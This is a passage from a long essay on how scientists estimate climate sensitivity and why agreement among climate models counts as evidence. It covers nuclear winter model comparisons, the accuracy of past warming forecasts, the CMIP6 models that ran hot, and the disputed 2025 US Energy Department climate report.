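which implies a sensitivity of about 2.6 °C. But the forcing includes an aerosol effect of −1.1 watts, which could be anything from −1.7 to −0.4. The strongest aerosol cooling in that range gives a sensitivity of 3.8 °C and the weakest gives 1.9 °C, from the same thermometer readings.

The calculation also assumes that feedbacks will not change. The eastern Pacific has warmed little in recent decades, which has helped preserve the reflective low clouds there. If those waters warm later, the clouds will thin and the Earth will be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than past warming suggests. Some of the estimates that led the IPCC to widen its range in 2013 were low because they did not account for this.

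Researchers who relied on one kind of evidence sometimes got extreme answers. In 2007 Stephen Schwartz inferred a sensitivity of 1.1 °C from short-term swings in temperature, and other scientists soon disputed his method. In 2016 Carolyn Snyder got a very high value from the ice ages, but she had not separated the effect of carbon dioxide from the effects of changes in the Earth's orbit and the slow growth and melting of ice sheets.

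### What narrowed the range

Between 2013 and 2021, scientists roughly halved the uncertainty in the total cloud feedback by studying each type of cloud separately with satellites and detailed simulations of small areas. Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence about feedbacks with the warming since the nineteenth century and the record of ancient climates. They found a 66% chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

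The gain came partly from the fact that each kind of evidence is weak in a different place. The IPCC chapter's figures show this, with "likely" meaning at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%:

| Evidence | Central estimate (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the feedbacks | 3.4 | 2.5 to 5.1 | 2.1 to 7.7 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5 to 3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
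| Ancient climates | 3.3 to 3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Observations linked to sensitivity across models | 2.4 to 3.3 | not given | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| All combined | 3 | 2.5 to 4 | 2 to 5 |

The physics of the feedbacks doesn't rule out 6 °C, but a sensitivity that high is hard to reconcile with the last ice age. As a rough illustration, suppose that larger ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas concentrations and more dust reduced the Earth's energy balance by 8 watts per square metre at the coldest point of the ice age. Doubled carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts per square metre, so even a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would have made the world 8 ÷ 3.93 × 4.5 ≈ 9 °C colder than in preindustrial times. Most reconstructions give 5 to 7 °C. A sensitivity below 2 °C fits badly with all three kinds of evidence that Sherwood's group used.

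The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because four of the IPCC chapter's twelve principal authors also worked on the 2020 paper. The IPCC range also rests partly on judgement. The IPCC set each "likely" limit about halfway between the best estimate and the "very likely" limit, to the nearest half degree. It has only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C, and high confidence in the other limits.

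Even so, the IPCC's 2021 revision is better than a compromise between models, because the IPCC stopped counting the sensitivities that models produced as direct evidence. It had once relied mainly on them. The assessed range narrowed even though some of the newest models had sensitivities above 5 °C.

### A prediction about the stratosphere

In Manabe and Wetherald's simulations, more carbon dioxide warmed the surface but also cooled the stratosphere, which surprised people at the time. *Stratospheric cooling explained* (Jeevanjee, 2026) recounts how satellites eventually confirmed this result.

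Ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, and carbon dioxide cools it by emitting infrared. Extra carbon dioxide emits more at the same temperature while the heating from ozone stays about the same, so the stratosphere cools until emission and heating balance again. A brighter sun would warm both the surface and the stratosphere. The surface has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, which is good evidence that the sun is not the main cause of recent warming.

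Cohen and colleagues worked out how large the cooling should be. Near the top of the stratosphere, each doubling widens the part of the spectrum in which carbon dioxide can radiate to space by about 30%. By roughly the same fourth-power rule, a 7.5% fall in temperature, about 20 °C, would cancel this. But colder ozone and water vapour also emit less, which does 60% of the work, and so

cooling = 0.4 × (0.3 ÷ 4) × 260 ≈ 8 °C

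The cooling is close to zero at the bottom of the stratosphere. Between 1980 and 2014, carbon dioxide rose from 339 to 399 parts per million, nearly a quarter of a doubling, so the top of the stratosphere should have cooled by about 2 °C. The group's simulation of those years broadly matches satellite measurements at several heights.

For a long time this test was harder to interpret because industrial chemicals were also cooling the stratosphere, especially its lower part, by destroying ozone. Scientists could attribute the cooling to carbon dioxide only once they had reliable measurements from higher up, where ozone loss matters less. The stratosphere has cooled by about 2 °C since the mid-1980s, more than ten times as much as it would have without human emissions of carbon dioxide, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A New Study Explains How Carbon Dioxide Cools the Upper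 Atmosphere*.

The simulations by Cohen's group held the surface temperature fixed, so they reproduced the stratospheric cooling without any assumption about surface feedbacks. Predicting this cooling therefore doesn't require knowing the climate sensitivity, and the prediction's success can't be used to distinguish a sensitivity of 2 °C from one of 5 °C. The cooling does increase the forcing from carbon dioxide by about half, because a colder stratosphere sends less heat to space. The figure of 3.93 watts already includes this increase.

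### The case for more than 3 degrees

Hansen, whose early model helped to set Charney's range, now thinks the IPCC's best estimate is too low. He, Pushker Kharecha and colleagues make the case in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025). In a letter explaining it that February, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) argue that a sensitivity of about 3 °C would match the observed warming if aerosol cooling had stayed constant over the decades they examine. They think aerosol cooling was growing and offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases, so the sensitivity must be higher. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), they claim more than 99% confidence that it is substantially above 3 °C.

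The logic is sound, as the aerosol calculation above shows, but Hansen and his colleagues start from the premise that aerosol cooling grew between 1970 and 2005. The IPCC's best estimate does not show that growth, and nobody measured the global effect of aerosols on clouds in 1970. Hansen also attributes much of the recent acceleration in warming to cleaner shipping fuel, which has left fewer sulphate particles to brighten clouds over the oceans. Inside Climate News' *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration* mentions other research that attributes the latest jump in temperature to several causes, including a warm phase of the Pacific.

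Hansen and Kharecha say that ice-age evidence gives the same high sensitivity, while Sherwood's group treats it as strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The two positions can overlap, and the estimate depends heavily on how cold the ice age was. With the 8 watts assumed above, a cooling of 5 °C implies a sensitivity of 2.5 °C, and a cooling of 7 °C implies 3.4 °C. A smaller forcing would raise both estimates. Because the result varies this much with the assumed cooling and forcing, 99% confidence is hard to justify.

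They also criticize the IPCC for relying too heavily on global climate models. This is only partly fair to the 2021 assessment, which set aside the models' own climate sensitivities but still used models to interpret every kind of evidence.

Another argument, from satellite measurements, rules out low values without supporting very high ones. Since 2001 satellites have measured the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the infrared it loses, and the imbalance has grown. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the measurements up to 2023 with 37 climate models. The trend in the total imbalance had no clear relation to a model's sensitivity, but the separate trends in sunlight and infrared did. The Earth is absorbing much more sunlight than before and losing much more infrared,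 while models with low sensitivity show only weak changes in both. All the models with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less fell outside the satellite range.

If that limit holds for the Earth, it rules out most of the lower half of the IPCC's likely range. But the test applies to particular models, and a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to its sensitivity. Myhre and colleagues checked two such reasons. Low-sensitivity models still failed when given the observed sea temperatures. Aerosols could explain the failure of a model with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C only if the models had underestimated the recent decline in aerosol cooling by at least half, which Myhre and colleagues consider unlikely.

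Seiji Yukimoto of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute takes that possibility more seriously. He led a later study which found that models generally underestimate the growing imbalance. He suspects that they misrepresent how clouds respond to aerosols, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*. If he is right, the models' failure to absorb enough extra sunlight would be weaker evidence about their sensitivity.

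If the loss of ship pollution explains much of the extra sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, as Hansen argues, then feedbacks explain less of it, and Myhre's case against low sensitivity is weaker. Hansen can still argue for high sensitivity from the earlier growth of aerosol cooling and from the ice ages, but he can't count the satellite result as independent confirmation. Both arguments need better measurements of how much aerosols change the brightness of clouds.

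## Why agreement among climate models counts as evidence, and when it does not

Climate scientists often trust a result more when many models produce it. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) reports a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on this reasoning. Scientists call a result robust if it persists when they vary the models, assumptions or methods behind it. But every climate model simplifies the atmosphere, and some of the simplifications are certainly false, so it isn't obvious why agreement among them should count as evidence.

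### Independent lies

The argument comes from ecology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, wrote that no manageable model of living populations can be general, realistic and precise at once. Biologists therefore have to make assumptions they know are false, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from one of those assumptions. His remedy was to study one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that we can trust a result if the models give similar answers despite their different simplifications.

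Levins also gave an example of a result that fails this test. In a standard equation for a population with limited resources, a faster growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Adding one term for individuals lost to predators can reverse this result, so Levins did not think biologists could assert it as a fact.

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that treating agreement among models as evidence means comparing models with one another instead of with data. If at least one model in a set is true, anything that all of them imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement doesn't prove that what they imply is true, because false models can share a false implication.

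Early nuclear winter models may have agreed because they shared a flaw. Turco and colleagues report that by 1990, models at three American research centres agreed that smoke which escaped the early rain would last about a year. Later models, which extended higher into the atmosphere, gave several years. If the later models are right, the earlier ones agreed on a figure that was too low because none of them extended high enough.

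### What a robust result says

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied to Orzack and Sober by working out what agreement could establish. His main example is the simplest model of predators and their prey. Let r be the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Over time,

average prey = m ÷ (a × b)

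average predators = r ÷ a

A pesticide that kills both species raises m and lowers r. If it changes each by 20%, there will be 20% more prey and 20% fewer predators, so a farmer who sprays an insect pest may end up with more of it. Biologists call this the Volterra principle. The same model also makes both populations rise and fall in endless, regular cycles. Adding a limit on the prey's resources removes these cycles but not the Volterra principle, which also holds if each predator can catch only a limited number of prey.

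Weisberg describes four steps in the search for such results. Researchers first look for a result that a varied group of models shares, and then for the structure in the models that produces it. Next, they turn the mathematics into a claim about the world of the form "other things being equal, if this causal structure is present, this result will follow". Finally, they change the conditions to learn what would break the link between the structure and the result.

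He agrees with Orzack and Sober that the search does not itself confirm the claim. Scientists believe it because they already have good reason to think that this kind of mathematics can describe this kind of system. The claim is also conditional, so anyone applying it has to show that the structure exists in the case at hand and that no other cause overrides it. For nuclear winter, the claim would be that if enough soot lies high in the atmosphere, the land beneath it will cool. Climate models can support this claim without providing evidence that the soot would be there.

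### Models with and without greenhouse gases

Lloyd argues that agreement among climate models can count as evidence because scientists have also tested the assumptions inside them. She uses simulations of the twentieth century from the IPCC's 2007 report. In one set, 58 simulations from 14 models included both greenhouse gases and natural causes, and their average closely matched the observed warming of about 0.8 °C. In the other, 19 simulations from five models included only natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions. The simulations in each set agreed with one another, but the second set did not reproduce the warming late in the century, so agreement alone can't be the evidence.

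The fourteen models share what Lloyd calls a causal core, the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation. Laboratory experiments have supported this core since John Tyndall measured the gases' absorption in the nineteenth century. The models differ in how they represent clouds, ocean mixing and other processes too small to simulate directly. Observations partly support each version but are too incomplete to show which is best. All fourteen models produce the warming, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one treatment of clouds.

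The models' match with the temperature record is weaker evidence than it looks. Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate scientist whom Lloyd quotes, made this criticism in 2007. He had found that models with a high climate sensitivity tended to use a smaller total forcing, mainly because they assumed more cooling from aerosols. Models with widely different sensitivities could therefore all produce about the right amount of past warming. The match is much better evidence that greenhouse gases caused the warming than it is for any one value of the sensitivity.

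Lloyd limits her argument to the causes of past climate change, where scientists can compare simulations with observations. Forecasts are harder to defend this way.

### When models agree about the future

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among models could show that a forecast is probably true, give scientists more confidence in it, or make their evidence for it more secure. On the first possibility, she reasoned that if at least one model in a group probably gives the right answer to a particular question, and all the models give the same answer, then that answer is probably right. The model that gets this question right can still have other faults.

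It is hard to show that the group probably includes such a model. One way would be to cover all the important uncertainties, but modellers did not design today's collection of models to do that. Another would be to point to a good record on similar forecasts, but nobody can yet compare a forecast for 2100 with the outcome. Parker called her findings "disappointing", because none of the arguments she considered worked for current climate models.

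Agreement among climate models is weaker evidence when the models can share an error. Suppose ten models forecast that a region will become drier, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a faulty treatment of clouds that produces a false forecast of drying. The chance that they are all wrong is then at least 5%, and adding a hundred models with the same treatment of clouds would not lower that minimum.

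Dethier describes doubts like Parker's as the apparent consensus among philosophers. He thinks the problem is relying on agreement, and he expects that scientists can learn more from the same models in other ways. A good example is the comparison of 37 models with satellite records of the Earth's energy imbalance, which worked because the models disagreed. If they had all shown the same trends in sunlight and infrared, scientists could not have used the satellite records to tell the low-sensitivity models from the rest.

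### Ruling out other explanations

Ten models can differ in hundreds of details and still provide little more evidence than one model does. Philosophers often used statistical independence to define which differences matter. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, found such formal definitions unsatisfactory and proposed one based on explanation. On this view, a new method adds support if it can rule out another explanation for the results so far. The method must be one that would probably have given a different result if that explanation were correct.

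Nuclear winter researchers did this in the 1980s, when they tested whether the cold in the TTAPS model came from its simplifications:

| Other explanation for the cold | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had no oceans or winds | Three-dimensional models with both | Milder average cooling over land, similar cooling in the centres of continents |
| The smoke absorbed too little infrared | A column model with more absorbent smoke | About 7 °C less cooling |
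| Rain would soon remove the smoke | A model that calculated its own rain | About 35% of the smoke still aloft 40 days after a July war |
| Cities would produce little smoke | No test in a climate model | Unknown |

Each of the first three tests could have eliminated most of the predicted cooling. None did, so they are stronger evidence than three more runs of the original model would have been. A test can also rule out one explanation while lowering the estimate, as the first two did.

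Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, argues that this explanatory account suits climate science best. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines its limits when the methods are models. One reason for caution is that a modeller who changes models is working out the consequences of different assumptions, while an experimenter who changes instruments is still observing the world. A new model that includes an ocean can show that an earlier result did not depend on leaving the ocean out. But without observations, no number of models can show whether the real atmosphere behaves the same way.

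Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, explains in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* that observations can indirectly support a result if they confirm other results of the models that produce it. For example, satellites have confirmed the stratospheric cooling that climate models produce, which supports the models' treatment of carbon dioxide and so gives some support to the surface warming they also produce. Lehtinen does not claim that such support makes a robust result highly probable.

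### Simple models that explain complicated ones

Scientists who run a large simulation may not know which of its thousands of calculations produced a given result. The American climate scientist Isaac Held discussed this problem in a 2005 essay, *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*. He recommended a model hierarchy, a set of models of the same system that runs from a few equations to a full simulation. He pointed out that biologists learn about complicated animals by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice. Climate scientists have to build their own simpler versions of the climate.

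When Manabe and Wetherald increased the carbon dioxide in their model of a single column of air and kept the amount of water vapour fixed, the column warmed about as much as the short calculation without feedbacks predicts. It warmed more when they let the vapour increase with temperature. Nothing else had changed, so they knew the vapour had caused the extra warming. Three-dimensional models also include winds, ice and changing clouds. If one of them showed no warming, scientists would know which steps to check first.

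Smoke models form a similar hierarchy, from a single layer over bare ground to three-dimensional models. The single-layer model produces more cooling, partly because it lacks the oceans and winds of the larger models.

Agreement between a short equation and a full simulation is useful evidence because the two are unlikely to share the same errors. A programming error in the simulation would not affect the equation, and the equation is short enough for anyone to check. But simple models leave out most of the processes that make precise estimates difficult. An equation for a column of clear air, for instance, can't predict changes in low clouds. A hierarchy of models, from short equations to full simulations, therefore gives good reasons to believe that carbon dioxide warms the surface, but it can't show by itself whether doubling the concentration would cause 2.5 or 4 °C of warming.

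### Ensembles and their family trees

An ensemble is a set of runs or models that researchers compare on the same problem. They may run one model several times with different starting weather, or change uncertain settings such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. They may also compare models of similar complexity from different research centres. The results show how much an estimate varies across different reasonable choices.

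However, the spread of the models' results is not a probability range. Lloyd notes that such collections of models are a matter of convenience, since nobody chose them to cover the possibilities systematically. If ten centres use similar formulas for clouds, their results may fall within a narrow range that misses the true value.

Models from different centres are also often related. *Climate model genealogy* (2013), by Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman, measured how closely the models' simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall resembled one another and arranged the models in a family tree. Most models were close to their own predecessors, and some were close to models from other centres with which they shared ideas or code. Norway's NorESM, for instance, uses a version of the atmosphere component from a model developed at NCAR in Colorado.

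A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30 models each have a typical error of 1 °C, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, which means that 30% of the variation in their errors comes from a shared source. The average of the 30 is then only as reliable as the average of

effective number of models = 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1

independent ones. Its typical error is about 0.57 °C. With no correlation it would be 0.18 °C. Increasing the number of models from 30 to 300 raises the effective number only to 3.3, because the average reduces each model's own errors but leaves the shared one.

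Scientists rarely know how correlated the models' errors are, because they would need the true answer to measure them. Similar results are a poor substitute for that measurement, since two models may agree because both contain the same copied mistake or because both conserve energy, as the real atmosphere does. Sharing well-supported physics is no reason to treat the models as fewer independent sources of evidence. Lloyd therefore wants models to share a well-tested core and differ in the parts that remain uncertain.

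### The 24 studies of nuclear winter

In their 1990 review, Turco and colleagues compiled 24 climate studies of nuclear winter. The models ranged from single columns of air to three-dimensional simulations, so the collection is partly a hierarchy and partly an ensemble. Some studies let winds carry the smoke, while others held it in place. They also differed in whether they included the daily cycle of sunlight, the heat stored in the ground and the infrared that smoke absorbs. All of them found strong cooling under widespread smoke with an absorption optical depth of about 1. After Turco and colleagues accounted for differences in the studies' smoke assumptions, the temperature drops in the coldest week differed by less than 50%.

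The agreement among these studies is substantial evidence that thick, high smoke would cool the land. They agree even though their models differ in many ways in the parts that critics had reason to doubt, and the cooling under forest-fire smoke is evidence that the same mechanism works in the real atmosphere. The agreement is weaker evidence for the exact amount of cooling, because some of it depends on the compilers' decision to halve the temperature drops from the one-column models to allow for the oceans. The compilers also chose cases that roughly matched the standard smoke scenarios, which researchers had studied more often than milder or more severe ones.

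Nor were there 24 independent teams. According to the review's references, Covey, Schneider and Thompson wrote or co-wrote seven of the studies. A Livermore group around MacCracken and Steven Ghan accounts for four, Stenchikov and his co-workers for three, and Malone's group at Los Alamos for two. Eight other sets of authors wrote one each. If all the studies from one group had the same error and different groups' errors were unrelated, a plain average of the 24 would be as reliable as an average of

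24² ÷ (7² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 8 × 1²) ≈ 6.7

independent results. The true figure could be higher, because the groups improved their models from one study to the next, or lower, because different groups used some of the same assumptions. Seven results from varied models would still be good support for the mechanism.

The models' agreement is not evidence about the source term. They took the amount of smoke as an input, so they would have agreed equally well if cities could produce only a tenth as much. Two of the 24 studies, TTAPS and a 1984 paper by Crutzen and his co-workers, also estimated the smoke, but from figures for fuel and fires that the climate calculations could not check. Correcting for different smoke assumptions also removed the largest disagreement from the comparison. At a given optical depth the models differed by less than half, whereas the average July cooling rises more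 than fourfold from SCOPE's lowest optical depth to its highest.

The later studies that all start with 5 Tg of soot also don't test whether fires would put that much into the atmosphere. The intercomparisons that the National Academies proposed in 2025 will test this only if they include fire models.

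## When warming forecasts and newer models missed

In 1988 James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published forecasts from one of the first three-dimensional models to project global temperature year by year. By 2017 their middle forecast had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%. Three decades after the 1988 forecasts, modellers finished a new generation of climate models, many of which had climate sensitivities well above the accepted range. Both times, climate scientists kept the physics of greenhouse gases and attributed the errors to something else. People defending a failing theory do the same, so whether the scientists were justified depends on the evidence they had.

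### Seventeen old forecasts

Hansen's group used three scenarios for future emissions because a climate model can't predict how much fuel people will burn. They expected Scenario A to prove too high eventually, built Scenario C around drastic cuts, and called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. Climate scientists writing on the website RealClimate (2019) point out that a model with perfect physics would still give the wrong temperature if its users assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. The actual figure was about 414.

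Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with measured temperatures. Fourteen of the projections came from eleven papers and three from IPCC reports. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to an earlier year if the projection ended sooner. Ten projections agreed with the measurements within the margin of error, four were too warm and three too cool.

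They then asked how much each model warmed for a given forcing. For each projection they worked out the forcing its authors had assumed, compared it with the projected warming, and calculated

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is an older estimate of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is the warming per doubling. This warming is lower than the equilibrium climate sensitivity because the oceans have not finished warming. Hausfather's group made the same calculation for the real world with five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of past forcing.

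Hansen's Scenario B had 54% too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mainly because it had too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of gases that includes many refrigerants. Dividing one error by the other gives

1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

so the model still warmed about 21% too much for its forcing. Part of the remainder comes from the comparison itself. Models report the temperature of the air everywhere, while the observational records use water temperatures at sea, which makes measured trends about 7% lower. Allowing for this leaves an excess of about 13%, which is within the uncertainty. The model's sensitivity of 4.2 °C, just above today's likely range, may explain it.

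After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. Eight failed at least one of the two tests. They include projections by the economist William Nordhaus and by Schneider and Thompson, who later wrote the reappraisal of nuclear winter, and older ones by Murray Mitchell and by Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider:

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
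| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Too high | Consistent |
| Nordhaus 1977 | Too high | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen 1981, one of two scenarios | Too low | Consistent |
| Mitchell 1970 | Consistent | Too high |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Too low | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | Too low | Too low |

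### Fair accounting or a rescue?

A correction like this could excuse almost any failure if scientists applied it only to forecasts that had failed, but Hausfather's group applied it to all 17. Mitchell's projection matched the observed temperatures but failed the test that included the correction, because its match had depended on two errors that cancelled. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the response, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. Rasool and Schneider's model had an unusually low sensitivity, which correcting for emissions does not change.

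The correction also relies mostly on measured gas concentrations, which don't depend on how much the Earth has warmed. And Hansen's group made their forecasts conditional on emissions from the start, not after the forecast failed.

The increase from 10 to 14 makes the improvement look larger than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The second test is easier to pass in one respect, because uncertainty about past forcing, especially from aerosols, widens the range of acceptable answers. The correction made the most difference where the assumed emissions had been furthest off. Scenario A's forcing grew almost twice as fast as actual forcing, and its score rose from 0.38 to 0.81.

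The method breaks down for Scenario C, in which forcing stayed nearly constant after 2000. A planet keeps warming for years after forcing stops growing, so dividing the warming by the change in forcing exaggerates the response. As a result, the same model passed the test with two scenarios and failed with the third. The 17 projections are also not all independent tests, since five came from Hansen's two papers. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four people who checked the projections, works at the NASA institute that Hansen used to direct, though the group published its code and data for others to check.

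On balance the correction is fair, but the corrected comparison tests only part of the original forecast. It supports the models' estimate of how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing. A government that wanted to know in 1988 how warm 2017 would be also needed to know future emissions, and Scenario B would have misled it.

### Why the newer models ran hot

Every few years, research centres run the same experiments with their climate models and pool the results. The sixth round, called CMIP6, supplied models for the IPCC's 2021 report. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2019) analysed the first 27. In the experiment they used, modellers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide and let the simulated planet warm for 150 years. The planet's energy imbalance shrinks as it warms. Extending that trend to zero gives an estimate of the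 final warming, and half of that is the estimated sensitivity to a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous round. Ten were above 4.5 °C. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C, but the increase could have been chance because there were so few separate research centres.

Most of the increase came from low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Clouds there contain both ice and supercooled water, which stays liquid below 0 °C. The newer models generally start with more liquid and less ice, so less ice can turn into reflective droplets and damp the warming. Their low clouds also shrink more as the world warms. Zelinka and colleagues call the change in supercooled water a plausible reason for the higher sensitivities, but have not proved it.

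A small change in clouds has a large effect on a model that is already sensitive. On average, the low-cloud feedback rose by 0.12 watts per square metre per degree. If doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre, that increase raises a model's sensitivity from 3 °C to 3.3 °C, or from 4.7 °C to about 5.5 °C.

Some of the new cloud behaviour agreed better with observations, so Zelinka's group took seriously the possibility that the real climate is very sensitive. Alternatively, the old cloud error may have been offsetting errors elsewhere in the models, which the improvement then exposed. To tell which was right, they proposed checking whether the hot models could reproduce past climates and the temperature record since the nineteenth century.

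### Which observations the hot models failed

According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), many studies had found by the time the IPCC finished its report that the most sensitive models poorly reproduced historical temperatures and, where tested, the climate of the last ice age.

The historical record is the weaker test because a model with the wrong sensitivity can still match it if the model has too much cooling from aerosols, a problem Kiehl found in an earlier generation of models. Zelinka's group note that one hot model, CESM2 from NCAR, matched the record closely, while E3SM, from the US Department of Energy, did not.

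Industrial aerosols can't hide an error in the ice age. With the 8 watts per square metre assumed earlier for the ice age, a sensitivity of 5.6 °C gives

8 ÷ 3.93 × 5.6 ≈ 11 °C

of cooling, while most reconstructions give 5 to 7 °C. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and his colleagues ran CESM2 under ice-age conditions, and it cooled by more than 11 °C. The model that had done well on the twentieth century failed badly on a climate that its developers had not adjusted it to match.

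### How the IPCC weighted the models

Before 2021, the IPCC usually took the average of the models as its best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty, weighting every model equally. For its 2021 report, it combined three studies that gave more weight to models that matched the observed warming. It then averaged the result with projections from an emulator, a simple model set to the sensitivity range the IPCC had derived from other evidence. This gave 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the plain average of the new models, depending on the emissions scenario.

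The IPCC published these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers who study local floods or harvests still had to use the models directly, and many averaged them as before. In *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) asked them to stop doing this and suggested keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C. This is how much a model has warmed when carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. The rule excludes about 40% of the models, including any that respond too weakly.

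They wanted to keep the hot models. A sensitivity above 5 °C is unlikely but possible, and planners who have to allow for the worst case need simulations of it. Researchers can also study a model's results at 2 °C of warming, whatever year the model reaches it. A hot model gets there too early, but its rainfall projections for 2 °C may still be useful. Simulated drought in the American Southwest, for example, depends little on a model's sensitivity.

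The IPCC's decision to discount the hot models was not ad hoc. Zelinka's group had named the tests before the IPCC reached its verdict, the ice-age evidence came from outside the models, and the hot models could have passed. The timing does look suspicious, because the IPCC stopped counting models equally just when equal counting would have raised its forecasts. The researchers who wrote the *Nature* comment acknowledge in a Carbon Brief guest article that equal counting had worked well before largely because the models' range happened to fit the other evidence.

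Hausfather's group found that the models left after screening reproduce the IPCC's projections, but treating this as confirmation would be circular because the screening uses the IPCC's own range. Not all the evidence counts against high sensitivity, either. In the later satellite comparison by Myhre and colleagues, the models with low sensitivity failed.

### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy (2025) released a review of climate science by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it to support repealing its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. According to the executive summary, reprinted on the website MasterResource, climate models generally run "hot", and overly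 sensitive models and extreme emissions scenarios exaggerate future warming. Spencer had made a similar case in *Global Warming* (2024), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He put the warming of the past half-century at 43% less than models produce.

The report was right that some models are too sensitive, but climate scientists had already said so, and the IPCC had already lowered its projections to allow for it. The criticism is fair for studies of climate impacts that still use the plain average of the models, but not for the IPCC's own temperature projections. The 17 older forecasts also show no consistent bias towards too much warming. In a factcheck, Carbon Brief marked the passage about overly sensitive models as false, with a comment from Veronika Eyring, who helped to design CMIP6. It counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the whole report.

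In Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, Hausfather objects that the five used one graph from his 2020 paper's supplement to argue that carbon dioxide had followed the low end of the IPCC's scenarios. He says they left out the paper's finding that old models had done well. The graph does not show the IPCC's scenarios. It does show that most old forecasts overestimated carbon dioxide, by as much as 40 parts per million, but many also left out other greenhouse gases.

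The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply by more than 85 scientists. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) accuses the working group of choosing evidence selectively and misquoting research. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. faults both sides, writing in *Science is Not Team Sport* that the two documents together show how not to assess science. The National Academies reviewed the evidence separately that September and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

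McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, stresses that the report was a draft and that a lawsuit by two environmental groups stopped the work. That reasonably excuses errors in a first version, but the department has not corrected or withdrawn the report, according to AlphaGalileo's *DOE climate report ‘demonstrably incorrect’, say leading scientists in new analysis* (2026), and Wright still cites it.

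That complaint concerns a claim about a mechanism. The report stated, without data or references, that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, contrary to the models. Such warming would contradict the cooling that Manabe and Wetherald predicted in 1967. A summary in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026* (2026) traces the claim to an unpublished graph of tropical temperatures between about 15 and 20 kilometres up, in which the observed trends were wrong. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellites clearly show the expected pattern of a warming troposphere and a cooling stratosphere. The cooling of the lower stratosphere did slow early this century, but models can reproduce the slowdown, and carbon dioxide has little effect on that layer.

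### The heat of 2023 and 2024

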